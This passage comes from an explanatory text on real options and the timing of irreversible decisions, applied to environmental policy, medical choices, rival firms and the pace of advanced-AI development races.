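This is the strongest of the field results because of the size of the response. A company that demanded a fixed high return would not have reacted to volatility at all. A company that disliked risk, or whose lenders grew nervous when oil prices became erratic, would have reacted, but not for any particular reason by the amount that maximises the value of the well. A suitable degree of risk aversion could still produce a response of the same size by coincidence.

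All three field studies concern companies that sell a metal or fuel with a quoted price. These companies get free new information every day while they wait, and they keep the benefit of waiting. Public decisions about forests and coastlines usually have neither feature.

### What official guidance asks for

The OECD manual advises government analysts to compare developing a site now with waiting, not just with preserving it forever.

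The manual's figure for quasi-option value (QOV) is the value of waiting minus the value of developing now or preserving for ever, whichever is higher. This is the Dixit–Pindyck option value (DPOV), not QOV, and an analyst who compared it with the NPV would understate the case for waiting. According to the manual, the figure matters little, and the important question is whether allowing for delay changes the decision.

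The British Treasury's Green Book, the official guide to appraising public spending, recommends real-options analysis for projects that can adapt as uncertainty falls. A typical use is deciding whether to give a sea wall a wider base, so that engineers can raise it later if the sea rises faster than expected. The wider base costs more today and is worth building only if the option to raise the wall is worth the extra cost.

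American agencies follow Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on analysing proposed regulations. When time will reduce uncertainty and some costs are irreversible, the 2003 version treats losing the benefit of being able to delay as a cost of acting at once. It also requires agencies to count the harm that delay may do, for example to health or the environment. The budget office replaced this version in 2023, but an executive order of January 2025 directed it to revoke the replacement and reinstate the 2003 text.

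### The offshore leasing case

In *Center for Sustainable Economy v. Jewell* (2015), a federal appeals court in Washington had to decide how far an agency must go in counting the value of waiting. The Center, a non-profit organisation, had challenged the Interior Department's programme for leasing areas of the seabed to oil and gas companies between 2012 and 2017. It argued that the department had compared leasing with not leasing, without putting a dollar value on the chance to lease later with better information.

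The court agreed that delay brings a real economic benefit, because drilling may become safer and cheaper, scientists will learn more about the damage from fossil fuels, and other sources of energy may reduce the need for the oil. It still upheld the programme. The department had discussed the benefit in words without calculating it, and the judges thought this reasonable because there was no well-established method for doing so. They indicated that they might decide differently once such a method existed.

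The ruling thus requires agencies to consider the value of waiting but, for now, gives them an acceptable reason not to measure it. A company that holds a lease can still delay drilling, and the firms Kellogg studied used that freedom with some skill. But companies wait for news that affects their own profits, and they have little reason to wait for news about oil spills or the climate if other people will bear most of the damage. Selling the lease therefore ends most of the public's chance to act on what it learns.

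### Pricing a wild relative of corn

Fisher and Hanemann's corn example shows that a method for estimating quasi-option value would have to involve assumptions about what someone would learn. Almost every figure behind their value of $0.328 billion is such an assumption.

Fisher and Hanemann started from estimated supply and demand curves for American corn, in which farmers growing existing varieties begin to supply corn at $1.97 a bushel. They assumed that a new variety bred from the wild plant might lower this price to $1.25 at best, which would be worth $6.82 billion a year to farmers and consumers together. Developing the land instead could bring anything from a loss of $0.78 billion to a gain of $7 billion, with every value in between equally likely.

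On average, development is better. The planner therefore gains from the news only if it shows that preserving the area would have been better after all, and the average gain depends on how the plant turns out:

- If the plant proves useless, the news helps only when development would lose money. That has a 10 per cent chance, with an average loss of $0.39 billion, so the news is worth about $0.04 billion.
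- If the plant proves useful, it is sometimes worth more than the development would have been. The news is then worth about $1.19 billion on average.

With the assumed 25 per cent chance that the plant is useful, the average of the two is $0.33 billion. The next table repeats the calculation for other probabilities, keeping the rest of Fisher and Hanemann's assumptions.

| Chance that the plant is useful | Expected benefit of preserving | QOV |
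|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.03 billion | $0.05 billion |
| 10% | $0.31 billion | $0.15 billion |
| 25% | $0.76 billion | $0.33 billion |
| 50% | $1.53 billion | $0.62 billion |

Changing one probability that nobody could have checked can make the estimate twelve times larger. In the top row, about three-quarters of what remains comes from the chance of finding out that development would lose money, which has nothing to do with corn.

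Fisher and Hanemann say that in a real application, scientists would have to study the area, list its plants and animals, and guess the odds that any of them would lead to something valuable. In 1976, the year before the discovery, nobody knew that a perennial corn existed, let alone how cheap a crop one could breed from it. The analyst has to specify every result that future research might produce and give each a probability, which nearly requires knowing the results in advance. Kellogg could estimate the expected volatility of oil prices from the price of traded options, but there is no such market for undiscovered plants.

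Asking the planner what the information is worth, as Fisher and Hanemann also suggested, does not avoid the problem. The most a planner would pay for the information may differ from the least they would accept to go without it. The two amounts are equal if extra income can fully make up for the missing information, but a planner who thinks a lost species is beyond price would not agree that it can.

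### Estimates from forests, lakes and wetlands

The OECD chapter found only a handful of studies that tried to estimate QOV. In 2002, Erwin Bulte and colleagues estimated the effect of uncertainty about the value of tropical forest in Costa Rica. Uncertainty justified keeping more forest than if its value were known, but QOV mattered considerably less than how the forest's benefits to the rest of the world are counted and how fast its value will rise as forests become scarcer. An earlier study by Albers and colleagues suggests the same. A government that can make only one improvement to its appraisal of a forest may do better to work on one of these two factors than on QOV.

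Surveys of the public have produced much larger figures. Corrigan, Kling and Zhao asked 158 people about cleaner water in Clear Lake, Iowa, and estimated the compensation they would need to commit to the improvement now instead of deciding a year later, when they would know more about its value to them. The estimate was more than 75 per cent of their average total willingness to pay. Strazzera and colleagues found that residents on the coast of Sardinia would pay extra for cautious plans to improve a wetland when they heard that scientists might still learn more about it.

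These surveys measure how much people want to keep a choice open, not how much they would gain by doing so. The respondents had no reason to work out how likely the year's news was to change their minds, and the Iowa sample was small. Their caution counted against cleaning the lake in Iowa but in favour of protecting the wetland in Sardinia.

Estimates are scarce partly because a decision-maker who has already worked out the best plan does not need one, a point the OECD chapter makes by quoting a textbook by Freeman and colleagues. In practice, this means drawing a decision tree that includes the option of waiting, and checking how far the assumed odds can move before the best branch changes. For example, using Fisher and Hanemann's figures and assuming that immediate development brings $0.2 billion more in current benefits than preserving the land, the government should wait if the plant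 has a 25 per cent chance of being useful and develop if the chance is 10 per cent.

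## When waiting is irreversible too

A government that postpones a motorway through a forest can still build it a year later, but other options can disappear during a delay. An employer may give a job to someone else while the first candidate thinks it over, and a tumour that a surgeon could remove in March may have spread by June. People who wait in such cases may learn what they should have done only when they can no longer do it. This is two-sided irreversibility, in which acting and waiting each rule out some futures.

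### Sunk costs against lasting damage

A law that makes power stations install filters commits money that nobody can recover if the pollution turns out to be fairly harmless. Without the law, pollution builds up, and nobody can remove it if it turns out to be dangerous. Pindyck (2001) argues in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* that the first kind of irreversibility makes ordinary cost-benefit analysis too favourable to early action, while the second makes it too unfavourable.

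In his example, a government can make a one-time payment of $2 billion to permanently end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton does $20 of damage each year it stays in the environment, 2 per cent of the accumulated pollutant disappears each year, and the discount rate is 4 per cent. Ending emissions now prevents damage worth $2.5 billion, so the net present value (NPV) is $500 million. In ten years, the government will learn whether each ton will do $10 or $30 of damage a year from then on, with equal odds. Ending emissions will be worth the $2 billion only if the figure is $30.

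A government that waits keeps its $2 billion for ten years and then has a 50% chance of spending it. But it suffers the damage from ten more years of emissions, and from all later emissions if the figure is $10 and the government lets them continue. The table shows these amounts in today's money, for the original decay rate and a slower one.

| | 2% of the pollutant disappears each year | 1% disappears each year |
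|---|---|---|
| Expected saving on the policy's cost | $1,330 million | $1,330 million |
| Damage from ten more years of emissions | $824 million | $989 million |
| Expected damage from later emissions | $419 million | $503 million |
| Net gain from waiting | $87 million | −$162 million |

With the slower decay, the government should act at once. But slower decay also raises the NPV of acting to $1 billion, because each ton does damage for longer. If the policy cost $2.5 billion instead, bringing the NPV back to $500 million, waiting would again be better, by $170 million. The decay rate affects the choice here only by changing how much damage the policy prevents, which an ordinary NPV calculation already includes.

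The timing also depends on how low the damage might turn out to be. If the damage per ton could be $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30, the average is the same, but the gain from waiting rises to $506 million at the original decay rate and $341 million at the slower one. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", the counterpart of Bernanke's. If the pollution proves very harmful, the government will have ended emissions by then under either plan. It regrets having acted early only if the pollution proves harmless.

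At the original decay rate, the government should act now if it could later cancel the policy and recover more than about 75 per cent of the $2 billion.

An earlier model, in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998), lets the government act at any date while the damage per ton varies at random. If total damage is proportional to the stock of pollutant, the government should act when the damage per ton reaches the ordinary break-even level multiplied by the same kind of factor as in McDonald and Siegel's problem. This factor does not depend on how long the pollutant lasts. *A remark on R.S. Pindyck* confirms this solution but finds that Pindyck's published solution for damage that rises with the square of the stock is wrong.

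### When past inaction limits later choices

Lasting damage also affects timing if it restricts what people can do later. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, gives climate change as an example. People can cut emissions to zero but hardly below that, so the build-up of greenhouse gases constrains them if they may one day want negative emissions. The build-up also matters if deep cuts cost disproportionately more than shallow ones, since a small cut today then avoids a much larger expense later.

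Pindyck reviewed several climate models that include both irreversibilities. In a 1996 model by Charles Kolstad, the net effect depends on how fast greenhouse gases leave the air compared with how fast equipment for cutting emissions wears out, and on the expected benefit of the cuts. In another from the same year, only the sunk cost of equipment mattered, because warming was slow enough for people to make up for past emissions by cutting slightly more later. In a 2003 model by Fisher and Narain, the effect of sunk costs was also much the larger of the two.

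Models that include a possible catastrophe can favour earlier action, depending on the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe occurs if it has not already occurred. In a 1994 model by Clarke and Reed, people should pollute more if the hazard rate is constant, because their pollution does not affect when the catastrophe comes. They should pollute less if the hazard rate rises steeply with the stock of pollutant. Pindyck concluded that research up to 2006 had not settled whether to cut emissions sharply at once. The models that favoured strict cuts had more or less assumed the catastrophe rather than inferring its likelihood from evidence.

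Sims and Finnoff (2014), in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, describe two thresholds that guide policy when environmental and economic irreversibilities are both present. Sims writes elsewhere that the economic effect is often larger, and re-examines this claim for damage that begins at an avoidable tipping point.

The environmental effect is clearest if inaction ends the choice altogether. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, considered a lake that is losing its trout to pollution. If another species replaces the trout, the trout may never return, even after the water is clean. They call a period critical if letting pollution continue through it means that no later news could make control worthwhile. News is then useless to a government that did nothing, but may still help one that controlled the pollution decide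 whether to stop. Expecting to learn therefore favours acting, the reverse of what it favours for the forest.

The reversal depends on the government being able to stop controlling pollution, and on when the damage occurs. If the trout would survive one more period of pollution, a government that does nothing now can still use whatever it learns during that period. Fisher and Hanemann show that expecting to learn may then favour either choice. They also distinguish physical from economic irreversibility. A steel mill beside the lake could become a bowling alley, but the decision to build it is economically irreversible if nobody expects the conversion ever to be profitable.

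### Why "keep your options open" gives no answer

Many laws and treaties give special weight to irreversible harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration, for example, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) discusses a similar principle, that regulators who face a permanent loss of unknown size should pay something to remain able to prevent it. Richard Posner, an American judge, likewise argued for early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions because they would buy an option to stop or slow global warming more cheaply later.

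Sunstein thinks Posner's argument is correct but leaves out the irreversible losses on the other side. The cuts require investments that nobody can recover, and they may lead countries to build more nuclear power stations, which carry lasting risks. He writes that such problems often involve "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". A principle that requires regulators to avoid every irreversible harm may therefore forbid both making the cuts and waiting.

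A loss can also be irreversible without being important. Sunstein points out that every loss is permanent in some sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back, and if a government delays an oil project by five years, nobody can have the oil when it would otherwise have been available. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible too, but hardly calls for special precautions. Sunstein concludes that everything depends on the likelihood and size of the losses on all sides. He favours greater investment in cutting emissions because he thinks the losses from climate change are large enough to justify it.

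There isn't always a neutral default, either. Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes the precautionary principle as insisting on paying a premium to "freeze the status quo". With climate change, a government could freeze either its policy or the amount of greenhouse gas in the air. If it freezes its policy, the gas keeps building up, and freezing the amount of gas requires a drastic change in policy. Bewley's rule of staying with the status quo had the same difficulty with the salt marsh and the farmland.

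### A rule for a chance that may not last

A simple model shows how to weigh the two sides. Suppose a patient can have an operation now or wait for a test. All payoffs are measured against never having the operation, so the harm that the illness does if nobody treats it is already part of the comparison. The model uses these quantities:

- p is the chance that the operation would succeed, for a gain of G; otherwise it brings a loss of L
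- d is the chance that the test detects a case in which the operation would fail; the test never raises a false alarm
- s is the chance that the operation is still possible after the test
- δ is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of benefit received after the wait (and not the payout rate, as in the earlier formulas)

The average payoff from operating now is

E = pG − (1 − p)L

and the model assumes that this is positive. If the patient waits and the test gives a warning, they refuse the operation and get zero. If it gives no warning, they go ahead. The test therefore saves them an average loss of (1 − p)dL, provided that the operation is still possible, and waiting is worth

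δs[E + (1 − p)dL]

Waiting is better than operating now if this is greater than E, which gives the rule

δs(1 − p)dL > (1 − δs)E

The left side is the average loss that the news prevents, reduced for delay and for the chance that the news comes too late. The right side is the part of the operation's expected value that the patient gives up by waiting. If the chance to act is certain to last (s = 1), the condition becomes Bernanke's rule of comparing the value lost through delay with the value of the information. If s = 0, the choice is now or never and the patient should have the operation at once, as under the NPV rule.

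If p is 0.9, G is 100, L is 300 and δ is 0.95, operating now is worth 90 − 30 = 60. The table gives the value of waiting.

| Chance that the operation is still possible (s) | Test detects every bad case (d = 1) | Test detects half (d = 0.5) | Test detects a quarter (d = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 85.5 | 71.3 | 64.1 |
| 0.9 | 77.0 | 64.1 | 57.7 |
| 0.7 | 59.9 | 49.9 | 44.9 |
| 0.6 | 51.3 | 42.8 | 38.5 |

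With a perfect test, the patient should wait if s is 0.9 and have the operation now if it is 0.6. The two choices are equally good when s is about 0.70. If s is 0.9, waiting is better only if the test detects more than about 34 per cent of the bad cases.

In every cell of the table, both the operation and the loss of the chance to have it are irreversible, yet the best choice varies. Advice to keep options open would favour waiting in every cell, because the patient may still have a choice after waiting but not after the operation.

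The size of the possible gain affects the timing here, unlike in the widget example, because a patient who waits may lose the gain entirely. If G were above about 230 instead of 100, the patient should have the operation at once, even if the test were perfect and there were a 90 per cent chance that the operation would still be possible later.

False alarms would weaken the case for waiting. If s is 0.9 and the test detects every bad case, but also gives a false alarm for more than 22 per cent of the patients whom the operation would help, operating now is better. Operating now is also better if, during the wait, the illness does more than about 17 units of harm that a later operation could not repair.

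The survival chance s may be the hardest figure to estimate honestly. A seller who wants a quick answer has reason to exaggerate the risk that an offer will lapse, and a buyer who dislikes deciding has reason to understate it. The break-even value helps because they only need to agree on whether s is above or below it.

### If acting now would lose on average

If E is negative, the patient should not have the operation now, no matter how likely they are to lose the chance later. If the operation succeeds only 70 per cent of the time, operating now is worth 70 − 90 = −20, which is worse than never operating. With a perfect test, waiting is worth about 60 if s is 0.9 and about 7 if s is 0.1, so waiting is better in both cases.

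The survival chance then determines how much it is worth paying to keep the operation possible, for example with a drug that slows the illness, but it does not justify acting before the news. If the test is poor, the patient may have no reason to have the operation at all. In this example, the test has to detect more than 22 per cent of the bad cases before it is worth operating when the test gives no warning.

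### If waiting makes the action safer

Surgeons may also improve the operation while the patient waits. Suppose there is no test, but with probability m the improvement turns a case that would have failed into a success. Each such case brings the patient a gain of G instead of a loss of L, so waiting is better if

δs(1 − p)m(G + L) > (1 − δs)E

With the original figures and s equal to 0.9, waiting is better than acting now if m, the share of bad cases that surgeons can repair, is above about 25 per cent. A repair is worth more than a warning because a warning avoids the loss of 300, while a repair also brings the gain of 100. If surgeons can repair half of the bad cases, waiting is worth 68.4, compared with 64.1 if a test detects half.

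This is a reason to wait even if nobody learns anything about the individual case, so it is not part of the quasi-option value. It also depends on someone doing the work. If surgeons learn to operate more safely only by operating, a patient gains from waiting only if other patients have surgery first.

Delay may also make the action more dangerous, as when an illness weakens the patient. If the test is perfect and s is 0.9, waiting is still better when the chance of success falls from 90 to 80 per cent, but not when it falls below about 70 per cent.

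### If nobody can agree on the size of the loss

People often cannot agree on a value for L, especially if the loss would be a species or a human life. They can still solve the rule for L and ask whether the loss is above or below the break-even value. With a perfect test, waiting is better if

L > (1 − δs)pG / (1 − p)

If p is 0.9 and s is 0.9, the patient should wait if failure would be more than about 1.3 times as bad as success would be good. If s is 0.6 instead, the threshold is about 3.9 times. Above 9 times, operating now is worse than never operating, so the patient should wait whatever s is. Two people who value the loss at 4 and 8 times the gain should both wait, whether s is 0.9 or 0.6.

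If the loss is treated as infinite, the test no longer helps. If it misses even one bad case in a million, the average payoff from operating after the test is infinitely negative, so the patient could never have the operation. If refusing the operation might also bring an infinite loss, both choices have an infinitely negative average payoff and the rule can't rank them.

Sunstein's second conception of irreversibility, which he takes from environmental ethics, holds that some losses differ in kind from money and from each other, and that putting them all on a single scale misrepresents why people care about them. It does not claim that these losses have infinite value, and he adds that it offers a way of thinking about them, not a particular policy. Someone who holds this view may accept that losing a species is worse than delaying a dam and still refuse to say how many times worse. The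 rule then gives an answer only if the break-even figure is so low or so high that the refusal does not matter. Otherwise, they can still estimate how likely the harm is, how long the chance to act will last and how much they would learn by waiting, but they have to weigh the loss against the gain without a formula.

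## When a rival may act first

A chance to act may also disappear because a rival takes it. How long it lasts then depends on what the rivals expect of each other. Economists call it preemption when someone acts early because a rival would otherwise act first.

Suppose two firms want to build the widget factory, but the town will license only one. If both apply on the same day, the town tosses a coin, and the loser pays nothing and earns nothing. If both firms wait a year, they will both apply if the price has risen, so waiting is worth half as much to each as it would be to a firm without a rival.

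| Cost of factory | Building now | Waiting, with no rival | Waiting, if the rival also waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $500 | $477 | $239 |
| $800 | $300 | $386 | $193 |
| $1,000 | $100 | $295 | $148 |
| $1,200 | −$100 | $205 | $102 |

With no rival, a firm should wait before building the $800 factory. With a rival, it should apply at once, because even if the rival waits, applying is worth $300 and waiting only $193. The two firms would earn more between them if both waited, but each does better by applying, whatever the other does. If the factory costs $1,000, a firm should wait if its rival will wait and apply if its rival will apply, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

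### When leading is worth no more than following

These firms can move only once a year. If they could move at any moment, a firm that knew its rival's date would move just before it, and the rival would then move earlier still. In Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's 1985 analysis of this game, the first move gets earlier until leading is worth no more than following. One firm then moves, and the other follows on its own best date.

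Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applies the game to AI developers. The manuscript is preliminary and has not been peer reviewed, but its formulas give an illustration. Suppose a system's quality rises towards 1, reaching 0.63 after a year of development and 0.86 after two. The first firm to release gets two-thirds of the market, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. A firm without rivals would release after 2.4 years, at a quality of 0.91. With a rival, one firm releases in under six months, at a quality of 0.37, and the other after 2.4 years. Each firm's position is then worth 0.24, where 1 is the value of the whole market for a perfect system today. If both could commit to releasing together after 2.4 years, each would get 0.36.

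Qi also concludes that a compulsory wait between announcing a system and releasing it would make firms announce earlier, with worse systems, but the model's payoffs do not imply this. A wait that applies equally to both firms reduces the values of leading and following in the same proportion, so the two values are still equal at the same date.

### Rivals facing uncertain profits

Steven Grenadier, Helen Weeds, and Kuno Huisman and Peter Kort combined preemption with real options. In their models the project's value changes at random, and firms decide when to invest by looking at its current value instead of choosing a date in advance. If the first firm to invest gets everything, each firm invests as soon as the project is worth its cost, which is the ordinary net present value (NPV) rule. In the earlier example with 20 per cent volatility, an investor with no rivals would wait until the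 project was worth twice its cost.

Competition does not always reduce the value of waiting. Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, studied two firms deciding when to start competing research projects. Starting first does not secure the patent, because the research may take years to succeed and the rival can respond by starting too. In one type of equilibrium, one firm starts early and competition reduces the value of waiting. In the other, both firms hold back for fear of setting off a race, and start later than a single firm would. Mutual delay becomes possible when the patent's value is volatile enough and research success is uncertain enough.

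Greater uncertainty has a similar effect on the two widget firms. If the factory costs $900, applying now is worth $200 and mutual waiting is worth $170. If next year's price were $170 or $30 instead of $150 or $50, mutual waiting would be worth $220, so both firms could wait without being tempted to apply.

Ambiguity can also weaken preemption. Hellmann and Thijssen studied two firms, one of which is unsure how fast the market will grow and judges each choice by its worst case. If that firm leads, its worst case may be fast growth, which brings the rival in sooner. The firm therefore values leading less and has less reason to hurry.

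### A catastrophe that both sides would suffer

In these models, a firm that moves too early loses at most what it invested. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a race in which a mistake harms everyone. Two countries or companies are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do all the intellectual work that people do. The model uses these quantities:

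- V is the value of AGI if it is safe, and I is the cost of deploying it
- π is the chance that it is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research
- S is the share of the value that goes to the side that did not deploy
- D is the loss to each side if AGI proves unsafe

The payoffs from leading and following are

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when they are set equal. Each side therefore deploys once V reaches

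V_P = I / [(1 − 2S)π]

which does not depend on D. A side that counted the catastrophe and had no rival to fear would deploy only if L were positive, which requires V to be above

V_S = [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

A planner who counted both sides' losses would wait until V reached [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π. The table gives the three thresholds if deployment costs 100, the chance of safety is 80 per cent and the winner takes everything (S = 0).

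| Loss to each side (D) | Both sides race | One side, no rival | Planner for both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 375 | 625 |
| 10,000 | 125 | 2,625 | 5,125 |

If V is 200 and D is 1,000, leading is worth −140 and following is worth −200. A side that expects its rival to deploy therefore deploys first, even though it expects a net loss. Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". It grows with D, because a larger catastrophe raises the second threshold but not the first.

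Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that does not attack can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger the reason not to start one. In the AGI race, holding back protects no one if the rival goes ahead. Tan concludes that even a serious accident would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

### Liability and a shared prize

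Tan proposes two ways of changing them. The first is a penalty that only the side that deploys would pay if its AGI proved unsafe. Because the penalty does not appear in the follower's payoff, it does not cancel when the leader compares deploying with following. If the winner takes everything, a penalty of 2D raises the racing threshold to the planner's. The penalty has to equal the harm to both sides because the leader's own loss of D does not restrain it, since it would suffer that loss as a follower too. If the catastrophe would also harm people outside the race, the penalty should be larger still.

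Nobody could collect a penalty after a global catastrophe, so Tan suggests that developers deposit the money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm follows. In the equations, by contrast, the leader pays the penalty only if the system is unsafe. With D at 1,000, that penalty has to be 2,000, but a guaranteed forfeit of 400 would have the same effect. Tan accepts that no developer could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and sees the rule as a target for severe harms that people would survive. Any smaller deposit would still raise the threshold.

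The second remedy is to share the prize, for example through a "windfall clause" that commits the winner to give away part of its gains. The racing threshold equals the planner's if the follower's share is

S* = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D]

This is 40 per cent if D is 1,000 and about 49 per cent if D is 10,000. With an equal split, neither side would want to lead, because the leader alone pays the cost of deployment. Safe AGI might then arrive too late or never. Tan regards some excess delay as a useful margin for error, arguing that people can recover what they lose by waiting. That would be wrong if waiting also permanently ruled out some benefits.

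### Is the rival certain to deploy?

The result depends on the winner taking nearly all the value. If the follower kept a quarter of it, both sides would wait until V reached 250 instead of 125. Tan argues that the follower's share would be near zero because AGI would give its owner decisive military and economic superiority, but this is a forecast that cannot be confirmed from present AI products.

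The cancellation also requires the chance of catastrophe to be the same whoever leads. When D is 1,000, a developer's threshold falls from 125 to 62.5 if it thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has 75 per cent. Tan calls this extra motive to deploy the "saviour premium". The larger the catastrophe, the sooner such a developer deploys. If it thinks its rival's system has an 85 per cent chance of being safe, the threshold rises to 187.5, and a larger D is a reason for restraint. A larger D is also a reason for restraint if the rival would deploy later, after more safety research. In Tan's model, the follower faces the same risk as the leader because the model compares them at the same moment.

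Most importantly, Tan's comparison leaves out the case in which both sides wait. If neither deploys, each gets 0 for the time being, which is better than the −140 from leading. When V is 200, each side should deploy if its rival deploys and wait if its rival waits. Throughout the suicide region, neither side gains by deploying if its rival waits. A larger D widens the suicide region and the range in which mutual waiting can hold by the same amount.

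Lisa Abraham, Kavner and Alvin Moon reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 RAND Corporation study. In Tan's account, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the advantage of moving first exceeds the harm from a misaligned AGI, so each side races whatever the other does. When the harm is larger, the race becomes a coordination game in which mutual restraint is stable. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, and that once a race is under way, each side assumes its rival will accelerate.

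That claim is about expectations, and the companies' leaders have expressed mixed expectations. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

Mutual waiting is also fragile in Tan's setting. If safety research will eventually make deployment profitable, each side expects the other to deploy on the day it does, and would rather deploy slightly earlier at a small loss than bear the danger without the prize. Both sides therefore move their dates earlier, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's game. Waiting can last only if something fixes the date, or if each side can respond to what the other does.

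### Rivals who can stop

Developers usually raise the capabilities of their systems step by step, which gives them time to respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that scale up their technology until they stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is scaling, a disaster that would end both firms' profits has hazard rate λ. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep the profits they have reached.

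If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither ever scales beyond the point at which λ equals the proportional gain in profits from scaling further while the rival does not. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

Suppose that scaling raises a firm's profits by 20 per cent a year, and that the hazard rate starts at 5 per cent a year and grows by 20 per cent a year. Both firms then stop scaling after about seven years. If the hazard rate starts at 10 per cent, they stop after about three and a half. Greater danger therefore restrains these firms, unlike Tan's. But in the first case, there is about a 53 per cent chance that the disaster happens before they stop. A monopolist would stop no sooner in this example, because it too would count only its own profits.

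Mutual stopping is harder to sustain if firms notice a stop only after a delay, or suspect that the rival would never stop. In one illustration, scaling raises a firm's profits by 50 per cent a year, a rival's scaling lowers them by 25 per cent, and the hazard rate is 1 a year. If both firms are known to be rational, racing until disaster is an equilibrium only if firms take more than 15 years on average to notice a stop.

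Doubts about whether the rival is rational matter more. With an average delay of two years, every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9 per cent. If each firm puts that chance at 50 per cent, the probability that two rational firms never stop is at most 4 per cent. With a hazard rate of 0.6 a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give a threshold of 38 per cent and a maximum probability of 37 per cent. When the danger is smaller, firms must be more confident that their rival is rational before they will stop, because they lose less by continuing to race.

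Faster detection can also do harm. It encourages each firm to keep scaling until it has seen the other stop, which can undo an arrangement to stop on the same day.

The model assumes that danger ends when scaling stops. If the technology remained dangerous afterwards, firms would weigh the gain from scaling against the danger it adds, not the total danger. A uniformly higher hazard would then prolong the race, because firms already likely to lose everything have less to protect. This would bring the model closer to Tan's conclusion, though for a different reason.

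### Rivals who can pause and resume

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let firms change speed whenever they like. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed, and there is a risk of disaster only while the more advanced firm is ahead of it. Firms can race at top speed or pace themselves, advancing together no faster than safety research. Racing at top speed raises a firm's profits at a rate α, and a rival's racing lowers them at a rate β. If the hazard rate is the same however far ahead of safety the leader is, the result depends on two cutoffs:

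- below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium, because both firms prefer it even when they move together
- between that and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria
- above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing forever is not, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does

If α is 20 per cent a year, β is 15 per cent a year, and safety research moves at half the top speed, the cutoffs are 2.5 and 10 per cent a year. If safety research moves at 80 per cent of the top speed, they fall to 1 and 4 per cent. Faster safety research therefore makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by matching its speed.

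Between the cutoffs, both firms can keep to the slower pace if each threatens to race for ever once the other does. This threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races. Below the lower cutoff, no such threat works. In the first example, firms would race at a disaster risk of 2 per cent a year, which the public might well find intolerable. The model counts only firms' lost profits, and firms that also cared about wider harm would find it easier to keep to the slower pace.

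The threat also depends on seeing what the rival is doing. Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so a firm may build a lead that outsiders cannot see. With the first set of figures, a 10 per cent discount rate and a hazard rate of 5 per cent a year, pacing can hold if internal progress becomes visible within about 4.7 years. At a hazard rate of 3 per cent, the limit is about 11 months. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can hold no matter how long the delay is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who report on unreleased models could shorten the delay and so reduce what a firm gains by racing in secret.

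## Models of when to deploy advanced AI

Racing developers may deploy too early because each fears that the other will. A single decision-maker in control of the pace would still have to choose a date, and several economists and philosophers have asked what that date should be. In some of their models the best choice is to wait decades, and in others it is to deploy at once. Most of the models include the same considerations as a patient's choice of whether to have an operation now or later, but they differ on the benefits and harms of delay.

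### Adopting a technology that may be hard to withdraw

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses across the economy, an outcome they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Schools, for example, may be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

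In this model, nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at a constant hazard rate, so each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. People learn about the risk only from the passage of time, whereas in Gans's model they learn by using the technology.

A sector should switch to the new technology when the extra output is worth more than the expected loss from being trapped with it. Suppose the old technology produces 1 a year in each sector, the new one produces 1.2 and improves by 2 per cent a year, and the discount rate is 5 per cent. There is a 10 per cent chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives at a rate of 10 per cent a year and traps half of the sectors using the new technology. A sector that switches therefore has a 0.5 per cent chance of being trapped in the coming year. If the damage would be 1.5 times the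 sector's output, being trapped would cost 20 in lost output from the old technology and another 20 in damage beyond what the new technology produces, both in present value. The expected loss is 0.5 per cent of 40, or 0.2, which equals the extra output. Sectors with less potential for damage should switch now, and those with more should wait.

After seven and a half years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming has fallen to 5 per cent and the new technology has improved. Sectors should then switch to it if a disaster would cause damage of less than about 4 times their output. Adoption is therefore gradual. Under reasonable conditions, it starts slowly and speeds up only once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

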